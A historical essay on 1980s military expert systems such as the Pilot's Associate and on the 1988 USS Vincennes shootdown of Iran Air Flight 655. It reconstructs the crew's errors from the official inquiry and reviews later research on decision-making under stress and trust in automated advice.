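### Knowledge that experts cannot supply

Rule-based systems depended on knowledge engineering, and getting knowledge from specialists was so slow and uncertain that the field called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, reviewed the method for the Air Force with cockpits in mind. One of his examples is an expert system that Westinghouse built for its equipment overhaul shop. The first version worked poorly. Its developers then talked to the test technicians, found that nearly all of them carried a notebook of useful tips in a back pocket, and added the tips to the next version.

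Westinghouse was lucky that its technicians had written their knowledge down. Stuart Dreyfus, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued at a 1985 conference that much expert knowledge doesn't exist as rules at all. In his account, which Martin summarises, a competent performer chooses a goal and works out which rules apply, while an expert recognises a situation as similar to a remembered one and knows what to do without reasoning. If he was right, a veteran pilot answering a knowledge engineer's questions is composing rules to explain decisions made without them. Dreyfus concluded that expert systems could reach competence but go no further. A competent system might still be useful to a pilot who is tired or flying a damaged aircraft.

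In *Transitioning Expert System Technology*, Davis, Meyrowitz and Shumaker describe how the Navy's artificial intelligence laboratory tried to automate the diagnosis of faulty electronics. The Navy used several hundred different electronic systems, and some of them had no expert troubleshooter to interview. Even where experts existed, they could not list every link between symptom and cause in a large system, so rules drawn from their knowledge were bound to have gaps. The laboratory therefore gave its program a model of how the equipment worked that it could use to infer the fault.

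That solution suits a radar, because its manufacturer has the design. An air force has no such design for an enemy squadron. It has doctrine for the fights it expects, and pilots trained in that doctrine. When a fight goes differently, officers can depart from doctrine, but a program whose rules come from doctrine can do so only where someone has written a rule that allows it.

### Four rules and a hidden fighter

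Suppose a cockpit adviser has these four invented rules:

- If an enemy fighter turns away and the distance to it grows, then it is withdrawing.
- If every enemy fighter on the display is withdrawing, then the threat is over.
- If the threat is over, then recommend returning to the planned route.
- If the threat is not over and fuel is below the reserve for another fight, then recommend flying home.

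Two enemy fighters approach. One drops into a valley, the radar loses it, and it disappears from the display. The other turns away at 20 miles, and the distance grows to 25. The program classifies this fighter as withdrawing. Because no other fighter is on the display, the program treats the threat as over and recommends returning to the planned route, which runs past the mouth of the valley.

As with the diverted airliner, the facts are correct and the rules have fired as intended, but the advice is wrong. The pilots who supplied the rules would not have forgotten the fighter in the valley, and for that reason they might never have thought to mention it in an interview. The recommendation also looks the same as it would if a single fighter had come and given up, because nothing in the rules marks where they stop being reliable.

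After the flight, a knowledge engineer changes the second rule so that the threat is not over until five minutes after any fighter has vanished from the display. This corrects the valley case. A week later, another pilot's opponents really do leave, and one disappears from the display because it has flown out of radar range. The pilot has enough fuel for the mission but not for another fight. The old program would have recommended continuing. The new one treats the threat as "not over" for five minutes, so the fuel rule, which nobody has changed, fires and the program recommends flying home.

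Repairs like this become harder as a program grows. G. R. Martins, a former director of computing research at RAND, warned in 1984 that adding a rule to a large system nearly always requires changing old ones, and that there is no obvious way to know which ones or how (quoted in Martin). A program with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs of rules that might affect each other, and one with 10,000 has almost 50 million. Most pairs never interact, but the engineer has to find those that do.

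Adding rules can help. The contractor TRW built an expert system for tuning radar identification equipment that was only 60 per cent effective with 77 rules but had improved substantially by the time it had 100. Unlike a radar, however, an enemy can change its behaviour to defeat the system. An enemy who discovers the five-minute rule can keep the hidden fighter in the valley for six minutes. Davis and colleagues note that military opponents deliberately try to create uncertainty, which rules already handled poorly.

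TRW reached a related conclusion from a mock battle in which Army intelligence officers used a system for collecting battlefield reports. The officers lost when they relied on intuition alone, and lost again when they accepted everything the system offered. One exercise is weak evidence, but TRW's engineers decided that people would always have to take part, because they saw unexpected action as the essence of a good battle.

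Smith, McCoy and colleagues, who studied flight planning, expect any such program's knowledge to be incomplete for a complex real task. As a remedy, they discuss "cooperative" systems, in which the person and the program work on the problem together. This would help a pilot who remembered the fighter in the valley, but not one who had never seen it or who had stopped watching because the program was watching.

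### The search for a generic expert system

DARPA wanted a generic expert system that developers could adapt to a cockpit, a fleet headquarters or a driverless vehicle, so that each system would not have to be built from scratch. It was to support programs with 30,000 rules and fire 12,000 of them a second, while existing systems could fire 50 to 100.

In 1984 DARPA gave the job to two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, with first contracts of about $1.8 million and $1.3 million. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had helped found both. Teknowledge proposed ABE, an environment in which different kinds of reasoning programs could work together. IntelliCorp was to extend KEE, an expert-system shell it already sold. Among other things, the new tool was to compare hypothetical situations, justify its conclusions and fall back on default reasoning when its rules did not cover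 a problem. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them in one program.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, believed that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for particular tasks and not to any general principle of intelligence. He thought progress would probably require many specialised programs. On his first visit to the West Coast contractors, he gave each one fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. He let the existing contracts run with less money but refused to extend them.

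ABE arrived late and without some of its promised abilities, although engineers used it to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate. Richard Fikes, the lead researcher at IntelliCorp, left in October 1987. The remaining staff worked on separate parts of the tool and never joined them.

Schwartz's cuts make it impossible to say that the idea received a full trial. However, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work on ABE, came to a similar view. He wrote in 1992 that the field still had no precise account of which problems rule-based systems could solve, and no theory of how to enlarge them while keeping them intelligible. A year later he wrote that the current technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence" (quoted in Roland and Shiman).

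Even a perfect generic system would not have mentioned the fighter in the valley. It would have provided better tools for reasoning, but somebody would still have had to supply the knowledge about air combat. TRW's engineers also found it hard to separate the reasoning from the knowledge, because the kind of knowledge in a working program affected the logic it needed.

### How to test an expert system

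Verification means checking whether a program does what its designers specified, and validation means checking whether that is the right thing to do in the real world. Brian Smith, a researcher at Xerox, drew much the same distinction on the 1985 conference panel with Dreyfus. Every program contains a model of its subject. Smith said computer scientists could compare a program with its model but had no tools for comparing the model with the world, so they could not predict when the program would fail. He wanted people to use expert systems only where they had good reason to trust the model. Randall Davis of MIT told the same panel that rule-based systems were certain to fail occasionally, because they would never contain all the knowledge they needed.

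Even verification is difficult, because the number of combinations to test grows so quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. A team that tested one combination a second would need about twelve days for the twenty facts and about 35,000 years for the forty. The team could skip many impossible or irrelevant combinations, but it would still need to know the right answer for each one it tested. In the valley case, a tester who saw only what was on the display would have marked the program's answer as correct.

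The Navy's laboratory tried a more promising approach. Its learning program, SAMUEL, searched a simulation for conditions that would make an underwater vehicle's control software fail. Such a search can find weaknesses much sooner than random testing, but only weaknesses that the simulation contains, so Smith's question about the relation between the model and the world remains.

The official evaluation of the NATO conference, which AGARD printed at the front of the proceedings, treated this as a practical obstacle. Its author, Edward Gliatti of the Wright laboratories, wrote that verification and validation had to improve before developers could prove that the technology worked and sell it to users. Few of the applications at the conference were ready for service, and the most advanced were mainly small systems for diagnosis and navigation.

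### Success as research

Banks and Lizza did not regard the Pilot's Associate as a failure, because DARPA had intended it to create demand for new technology, and the attempt to build the whole system had shown exactly which technologies were missing. The Good Science Project largely accepts this defence and adds that Lockheed's team learned a great deal about making several expert systems work together. The Army later funded a Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate under a five-year, $80 million research contract. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes it as the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. Its cockpit displays rearranged themselves to suit the crew's current task.

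Most expert systems of the period also remained experimental. Martin analysed a 1985 catalogue of 179 of them and found that 82 per cent were research or demonstration prototypes. Only nine were on sale.

The defence is weaker if the programme is judged against the Air Force's own target, a system ready to fly about three years after the 1988 demonstration. Roland and Shiman record that the programme was cancelled, though it had produced some useful components. Its managers had set out to explore what artificial intelligence could do for a pilot, but by 1991, before the cancellation, they were willing to use any technique that produced the behaviour they wanted.

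## July 1988: The Vincennes shootdown

While the Pilot's Associate still flew only in simulators, the US Navy already had Aegis, a computerised combat system, at sea. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's own recordings don't fit well with either of the warnings that writers on military AI have since drawn from the case, one against trusting machines too much and the other against trusting them too little.

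Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's magnetic tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes held second-by-second data on every aircraft the ship was tracking and most of the buttons its operators pressed. They contradicted the testimony so often that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why.

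### What Aegis could and could not do

Aegis joined a powerful radar to computers, screens and missile launchers. It tracked many aircraft at once, gave each a track number, shared the tracks with other ships and guided missiles to their targets. It was not an expert system, and it did not advise the captain on what an aircraft was or whether to fire at it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in endorsing Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

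The system did apply a few if-then rules. One labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, which no airliner of Flight 655's type could do. Two others were meant to alert an operator to any inbound aircraft, one at 45 to 55 nautical miles away and the other at 15 to 30. Flight 655 passed through both bands, but according to the tapes neither alert went off, and the report does not explain why.

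The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed a map with a symbol for every ship and aircraft. An operator could attach a short typed label to any symbol. The screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a separate panel on a console. To tell whether it was climbing or descending, he had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

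### The fight with the gunboats

*Vincennes* had arrived in the Gulf in May after deploying at short notice. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*, and since then the Navy had stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield its air force shared with airliners. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Under a standing order, American ships had to label every aircraft that came out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

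On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. At 06:15 Greenwich time, the crew of *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that one of the boats had fired at them. The cruiser and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43. Seven minutes later, *Vincennes*'s forward gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, where the crew gathered sensor data and directed weapons.

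### From take-off to missile launch

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, at 06:47. *Vincennes* detected it almost at once, 47 miles away and at 900 feet. An operator gave it the standard label for aircraft from Iran, "unknown assumed enemy".

The next clue came from the aircraft's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code. Military aircraft can answer in a format called Mode II, and both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, with the code 6760, for the whole flight. But *Vincennes*'s identification supervisor was using a separate device that queried only one small area at a time. When he selected the airliner, the device aimed at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner was. The symbol on his screen then followed the airliner as it flew away, but the device stayed aimed at Bandar Abbas. He left it there for almost 90 seconds,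 and it picked up a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew knew as one that Iranian F-14s used. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked on the airfield, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14. Several people in the room thought they had already heard the same thing from the ship's signals intelligence team. That team's operator denied having said it, and Fogarty never settled the point. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air tracks, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. The F-14 report stood, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. The screen then displayed the crew's guess in the same way as the radar's measurements.

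The guess was wrong, but it had some basis. The airport had ten civil flights scheduled that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol on each of the previous eight days, so an unknown aircraft taking off was more likely to be civil. But the last two F-14 patrols had both started at about 07:00, and Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 06:20. The actual takeoff, at 06:47, was closer to the patrols' start time than to the airliner's scheduled departure. The identification supervisor looked at the timetable. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, adds that the room was dark and that a difference in time zones made the timetable harder to read.

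Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was busy with the gunboats, and his screen was set to show them. He relied for the air picture on an officer he trusted highly and had moved to the seat beside him. That officer also had to radio the task force's headquarters. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, was left to coordinate the ship's air defence. Fogarty found that this arrangement made it harder for the trusted officer to check independently what the aircraft was doing.

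At 06:51 that officer told headquarters that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. Rear Admiral Anthony Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data, so he could not check the ship's report. At about the same time another officer in the room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. When the aircraft reached 20 miles he held his fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might send.

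Meanwhile the crew were broadcasting warnings on two emergency frequencies. The warnings correctly gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 06:52. Crew members were reading the climb aloud over the radio in the same room where, a minute later, others reported a descent. The pilot never answered. Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to the civil emergency frequency. The warnings also left out the transponder code, which would have made it clearer that they were meant for him.

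When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the captain began receiving inaccurate reports about it. The tactical information coordinator used every gap on the command circuit to say that it was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. The investigators concluded that about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Captain Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

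| | What the system recorded | What the captain was told |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as used by Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb from 900 to 13,500 feet | Correct until about 15 miles, then falling |
| Speed | About 350 knots at 30 miles, 385 at launch | Increasing |
| Course | Nearly constant and inside the airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |
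| Aircraft type | No measurement, only the typed label "F-14" | F-14 |

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone had determined the decision to fire, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and endorsed the report before Crowe did, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. That supports Crist's view, because a climb would have been one of the few pieces of evidence against firing.

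### Scenario fulfilment

The Navy's medical experts proposed that the crew had experienced scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously distort incoming data to fit a situation they already expect. In this account, the coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 coming to attack, and he perceived a descent because an attacking F-14 ought to descend. Fogarty accepted this as a likely factor, along with stress and the crew's fixation on their tasks. He also recommended a study of stress aboard such ships, and the Navy later funded a good deal of research on the subject.

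The best evidence for the idea may come from a different error. The officer beside Rogers recalled that after the captain ordered the crew to illuminate the aircraft with a missile-guidance radar, it seemed to turn towards *Elmer Montgomery*. A fighter pilot might well react to being illuminated. But the aircraft's course hardly changed, and the tapes show that the air-defence coordinator had not completed the authorisation, so the officer seems to have seen a fighter's reaction to illumination that had apparently not started.

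Scenario fulfilment is a less complete explanation of the false descent. The crew had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since 06:50, yet the altitudes reaching the captain stayed correct for more than three minutes afterwards. If expecting an attack was enough to distort the figures, the distortion should have started earlier. Growing stress might explain the delay, but the experts arrived after the hearings had closed and had to work backwards from the errors. Reasoning that way, one could attribute almost any mistaken report of an attack to scenario fulfilment.

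### Range read as altitude

Fogarty suggested a simpler explanation: the coordinator may have called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude, or he may have swapped the two figures when reading his console. The numbers fit well. The aircraft was at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. If someone then called out the range as "eleven, ten, nine", a listener who took these for thousands of feet would think the aircraft was descending.

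Crist's endorsement describes the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate a person would get by reading the range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but it was actually at almost 13,000. Neither Fogarty nor Crist notes this match between range and reported altitude. It does not prove what happened, but a misreading would explain these particular numbers, and scenario fulfilment does not.

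The two explanations can also combine. A tired operator who expects an attack might misread a figure and then miss the mistake, because the wrong figure fits what he expects. An operator who expected an airliner to keep climbing would have been more likely to check the figure again.

Other crew members also remembered a descent, and several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced that figure to the wreck of the airliner, which fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the first missile hit. Crowe noted that three people supported the coordinator's report but may not have reached their conclusions independently. If they were repeating what the coordinator had shouted, the four reports amounted to one observation. MYCIN's formula had the same problem with repeated evidence.

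### A display without a trend

Whatever caused the mistake, the displays made it hard to catch. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had objected that the system didn't display altitude trend. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy look at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He and the Secretary of Defense had visited a mock-up of the system, and it seemed to them that the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

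An upward arrow beside the symbol would have shown everyone that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to what the coordinator was saying. It would have especially helped Rogers, who did not normally read the figures on his console and left that to operators with more training. But the officer beside him had the correct altitude on the panel in front of him and did not look at it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Better displays make checking easier, but someone still has to think a check is necessary.

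The air-defence coordinator also had trouble with his console. When the system prompted him to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button five times before he found the right one, three seconds after the captain had turned the key. These errors did not cause the shootdown and, if anything, delayed it. But they show how an inexperienced officer coped with the console under pressure, and his post should have provided a second check on the air picture.

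Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the transponder device follow whatever aircraft the operator had selected. The second change would have prevented the original F-14 error. He also wanted ships to practise in crowded skies, for example by firing at some drones while others flew like airliners. In training, the *Vincennes* crew had sorted attackers from other traffic mainly by a coded reply that friendly military aircraft send. Airliners cannot send that reply, so the exercise had not taught the crew how to recognise them.

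### The reassigned track number

Rogers said instead that his crew had confused two aircraft. When *Vincennes* first detected Flight 655, Aegis gave it track number 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* had also detected the flight and reported it as 4131 over Link 11, the data link between the ships. Aegis correctly identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later the British warship HMS *Manchester* joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

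According to Cox, Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the other aircraft, a Navy jet on its way down to its carrier. Fogarty's timeline does not include this exchange. It may come from *The Twilight War*, a 2012 history of the conflict that Cox also used.

Dotterway (1992), an Air Force captain, had already examined the idea in her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. She used regression and correlation to compare the altitudes, ranges and times that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and she interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the results supported Rogers's account of both the track number and the second aircraft. She thought stress had mattered less than Fogarty believed. In her view, the main failure was that the crew did not tell two aircraft apart,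 and they received no feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

Fogarty's report says that no Link 11 track crossover occurred. He based this on a narrower finding, that the number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at the same time. Rogers's argument is about 4474, which belonged to one aircraft and then to another. Even if the data link worked perfectly, someone who remembered the old number could have asked about the wrong aircraft. The two accounts are therefore compatible on how the link behaved, but differ on why the crew believed the aircraft was descending.

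The tapes give Rogers some support. In the minute after 06:52, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, while it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although Flight 655 had reached only about 385. They might have been remembering the other aircraft's speed from that brief look, or a reading taken as the airliner fell.

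The timing counts against this theory, however. Fogarty's timeline implies that track 4474 disappeared from the system no later than about 06:53:45, 40 seconds after that operator looked at it and roughly when the false reports of a descent began. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of those reports, also remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he is unlikely to have been following the old number.

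Nobody can rule out that the reassigned number misled Rogers himself, because the tapes did not record what he or the officer beside him selected on their consoles. The number could explain one misleading answer to the captain, if the exchange in Cox's account took place. It does not explain well why the coordinator kept reporting a descent until the ship fired its missiles.

### What the crew of USS *Sides* saw

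*Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes* and had a less capable radar. Her captain, Commander David Carlson, heard that the aircraft was an F-14, had it warned by radio and pointed his missile radar at it. It did not react. Military aircraft usually carry a receiver that detects such a radar and airliners normally do not, so the lack of a reaction suggested that the aircraft was not military. Cox writes that Carlson also noticed the gradual climb and the absence of a fighter's radar signals, and judged the aircraft to be an airliner. But he assumed that *Vincennes*, with Aegis, had better information, so he did not share his judgement.

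Fogarty's official report records only that Carlson considered the aircraft no threat. Some of his reasons would apply equally to a real F-14, such as his points that the aircraft would not pass close to *Sides* and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Some of his crew were more definite. Two remembered identifying a regular civil flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

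If Cox is right, Carlson deferred to *Vincennes* because of her better radar, but its data supported his own view. Both ships had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civil code. Carlson heard the *Vincennes* crew's interpretation and trusted it as he would have trusted the equipment. His opinion might have been more reliable than theirs, because he was not fighting gunboats and could give the aircraft more attention.

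### Too much trust in the machine, or too little?

The officers who mattered most in the decision to fire trusted what their colleagues said and did not check it against Aegis, whose figures for altitude, speed and course were right. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had used the system's data as his only source, he "might not have engaged". Aegis also gave no advice. Writers often cite the shootdown as an example of automation bias, or misplaced reliance on a machine, but this is mostly mistaken for the decision to fire.

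Automation bias does describe smaller parts of the case, in which people trusted a display, or its reputation, without knowing how the information had got there. The identification supervisor accepted a transponder reading without asking where the device was pointing. The typed label "F-14" probably carried more weight because it appeared on the main screen, and Crist called the entry a "positive, authoritative identification". In Cox's account, Carlson abandoned a correct judgement because he believed another ship's system was better.

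More recently, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) made the opposite claim, that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected this. The paper uses the case as an example of the harm that can come from algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice. The official record contradicts this account. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and people had entered the only identifications in the system, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14".

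Some of the crew read the altitudes out over the radio and most of the others never looked, so they did not reject the correct data in any ordinary sense. Kahn and colleagues are right that a mistaken human judgement prevailed over accurate information from a machine. But rejecting a recommendation and failing to look at a number call for different remedies. More confidence in Aegis might have led Rogers to study its data, or it might only have made him more confident in the label on the screen.

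The word "might" in Fogarty's statement matters because the data alone would still have shown an unidentified aircraft coming from a military airfield, heading for the ship and not answering. The Mode III code did not prove that the aircraft was civil, because military aircraft could send one too. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label the crew would probably have done the same thing, since the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". The correct data would have weakened the case for firing without establishing that the aircraft was an airliner.

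### The dispute over the captain

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information and the little time he had, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He thought Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran. Crist supported Rogers but criticised the officer beside Rogers for passing on shouted reports as fact when he could have corrected them by glancing at his own console.

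Fogarty also recommended that nobody face disciplinary or administrative action. Cox writes that the whole chain of command backed this recommendation, but Crist marked it "disapproved" in his endorsement. The explanation is blacked out in the released copy.

These judgements are mainly about the last few minutes, but Rogers's critics begin with his actions earlier that morning. According to Cox, Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role than air defence, and that day he took his ship 50 miles from its assigned station before a superior ordered him back. He turned towards the gunboats again when the helicopter reported fire, and followed them into Iranian waters. When Less gave permission to shoot at the boats, he did not know this. Cox thinks the burst of fire near the helicopter was probably only a warning.

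The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters if the attacker still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. If Cox's reading is right, it undermines part of Rogers's defence, because the gun battle distracted him and rushed the crew. His decision could have been reasonable given that he had less than four minutes to make it, but he could still be partly responsible for having so little time and so much else to do.

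The public did not have the information to judge this properly in 1988. Crowe told reporters that *Vincennes* had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong, and the first public version of the report left out the finding that the ship had entered Iranian waters. Some other captains who had been in the area thought Rogers had caused his own trouble by being aggressive. A Navy camera team had been aboard, and Cox describes its film as showing confusion, shouting and cheering among the crew. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

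## 1988–1999: Research on decisions under stress and trust in automated advice

The builders of FRESH and the Pilot's Associate had worked mainly on putting more knowledge into the machine. Aboard *Vincennes*, the crew told the captain the wrong altitude for the aircraft even though the ship's computer had the right one. The shootdown turned attention to how people use the information a computer provides. Over the next decade, the Navy designed an experimental display to fit how its officers make decisions, and psychologists working with NASA measured how often people follow a computer when their own instruments contradict it.

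### Psychologists before Congress

Later in 1988, witnesses for the American Psychological Association testified about the shootdown to the House Armed Services Committee. *Peril for Pilots* (Squires, 1988) reports two opposite warnings. Richard Pew, a psychologist at BBN, which had written much of FRESH's language program, said crews may give a computer's recommendation more authority than it deserves and take a less active part themselves. Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas described crews so overloaded with data that they ignore it. In two recent airline crashes, cockpit recorders had captured crews saying their systems were "screwed up" when the systems were working and the crews had not checked.

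Helmreich thought that the *Vincennes* crew might have caught their mistakes with more training under stress, and that errors are less likely when several people verify the information. Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan also believed in training. He warned that people under stress may treat other people's judgements as fact, which is close to what the officer beside Captain Rogers admitted doing.

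Pew also told the committee that designers settle how much to automate when they define a system's basic architecture. Once sailors are using the system, moving a task from the computer to a person may require rebuilding the software. He wanted better methods for predicting, while a weapon system was still a concept, how its operators would perform with it.

Aegis fits this description. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, draws on an interview with Matt Jaffe, the engineer who objected to the missing altitude trend. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy its written specification, and the Navy's reviewers came back for one meeting of a few hours. The Pentagon's software standard relied on the "waterfall" model, in which developers specify, design, build and test in sequence, so operators first try a system when it is already expensive to change.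 The Pacific Fleet's officers, by contrast, had tried FRESH while its developers were still building it.

Jaffe was recalling events from decades earlier, and his side had lost the argument. But Congress's auditors, who had interviewed people about Aegis before the shootdown, also found many limitations in its testing. *Machine Failing* points out that Fogarty's 153-page report never mentions RCA. It also argues that information overload and awkward displays explain the crew's errors better than scenario fulfilment does. The Navy's research soon produced evidence on that question.

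### Watching warship teams at work

The Navy's main response was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme run jointly by the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and a Navy training centre in Orlando. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names two incidents that prompted it. The captain of USS *Stark* had held fire against an aircraft that then hit his ship, and the captain of *Vincennes* had fired at an airliner. An aid that only made captains more cautious, or quicker to shoot, would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely.

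The researchers concentrated on coastal waters, where warships operate close to possible enemies and many readings are ambiguous. An officer with complete data on an aircraft would use about twelve variables to judge what it was and what it intended, and two or three of them are rarely enough to decide. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was between those altitudes when the missiles hit it. A change of speed can be just as ambiguous, since a low-flying aircraft may slow down to aim a weapon or for a harmless reason.

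Kaempf, Wolf and Miller studied how officers in Aegis command teams assessed situations and chose what to do. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report the results in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. When officers assessed a situation, 87 per cent of their information exchanges involved feature matching, or comparing events with ones they had met before. Another 12 per cent involved building a story to explain facts that did not fit a familiar pattern. When they chose what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic under the rules of engagement 94 per cent of the time.

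The Navy also put experienced teams through simulated missions with their existing displays. The teams confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and attributed past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat to the end of the scenario despite new information.

These findings support the two simpler explanations of the *Vincennes* error, a confused track number and a misremembered altitude, because other trained crews made the same kinds of mistake when they were not under fire. They also partly support scenario fulfilment, since clinging to a first assessment is a mild form of it. But the researchers knew the *Vincennes* case and made their scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so the tests cannot show how common such mistakes are on an ordinary watch.

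### Recognising a situation or ranking the options

The figures from the Aegis ships matched a theory that was changing how psychologists thought about experts. Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, set out in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), describes how experienced people decide quickly. They recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind, which brings to mind a response that usually works. They then imagine carrying it out in the present case. If it would work, they act; otherwise they adjust it or turn to another, without ever scoring several options side by side.

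Many earlier decision aids assumed that they did. In the classical method, a person lists the options, picks the criteria that matter, gives each criterion a weight, rates every option on every criterion and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

Suppose a captain facing an unidentified aircraft can fire or warn it again. The captain gives the ship's safety a weight of 0.6 and the avoidance of civilian deaths a weight of 0.4. Firing rates 9 out of 10 for safety and 2 for avoiding civilian deaths, and a further warning rates 4 and 9. Firing then scores 6.2 and warning scores 6.0, so the aid ranks firing first. Changing the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, a difference no captain can justify in the time available, reverses the order, with firing at 5.85 and warning at 6.25.

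The ratings are a bigger problem than the weights because they depend on what the aircraft is. If it is an airliner, firing on it does not make the ship safer. Captains cannot fill in the table properly until they know what the aircraft is, and by then they do not need the table. For this reason, Hutchins and colleagues criticized earlier aids for concentrating on generating and comparing options when the hard part was assessing the situation.

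The complaint applies less to TATR's lists of airfields or FRESH's lists of replacement ships, because their users had hours and the rankings rested on calculations that nobody could do from memory. Klein's model most undermines the case for aids in cockpits and combat information centers, where users have minutes and the facts are uncertain.

It also describes what experts do without proving that they do it well. The *Vincennes* crew wrongly matched what they saw to a familiar pattern, an F-14 coming out to attack. A ranked list might make an expert consider an option that habit has hidden, and it might have helped the officers who kept their first assessment to the end of a simulated mission. Novices have more reason to use ranked options, because they remember few cases to compare with the one they face. Hutchins and colleagues allow that analytical methods may suit inexperienced people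 facing a new task.

Marvin Cohen, another contributor to Klein's book, took a position between the two. He argued that aids should support better versions of the strategies their users already prefer. Such an aid would help an expert recognise the situation and then notice when that recognition is wrong.

### Evidence for and against

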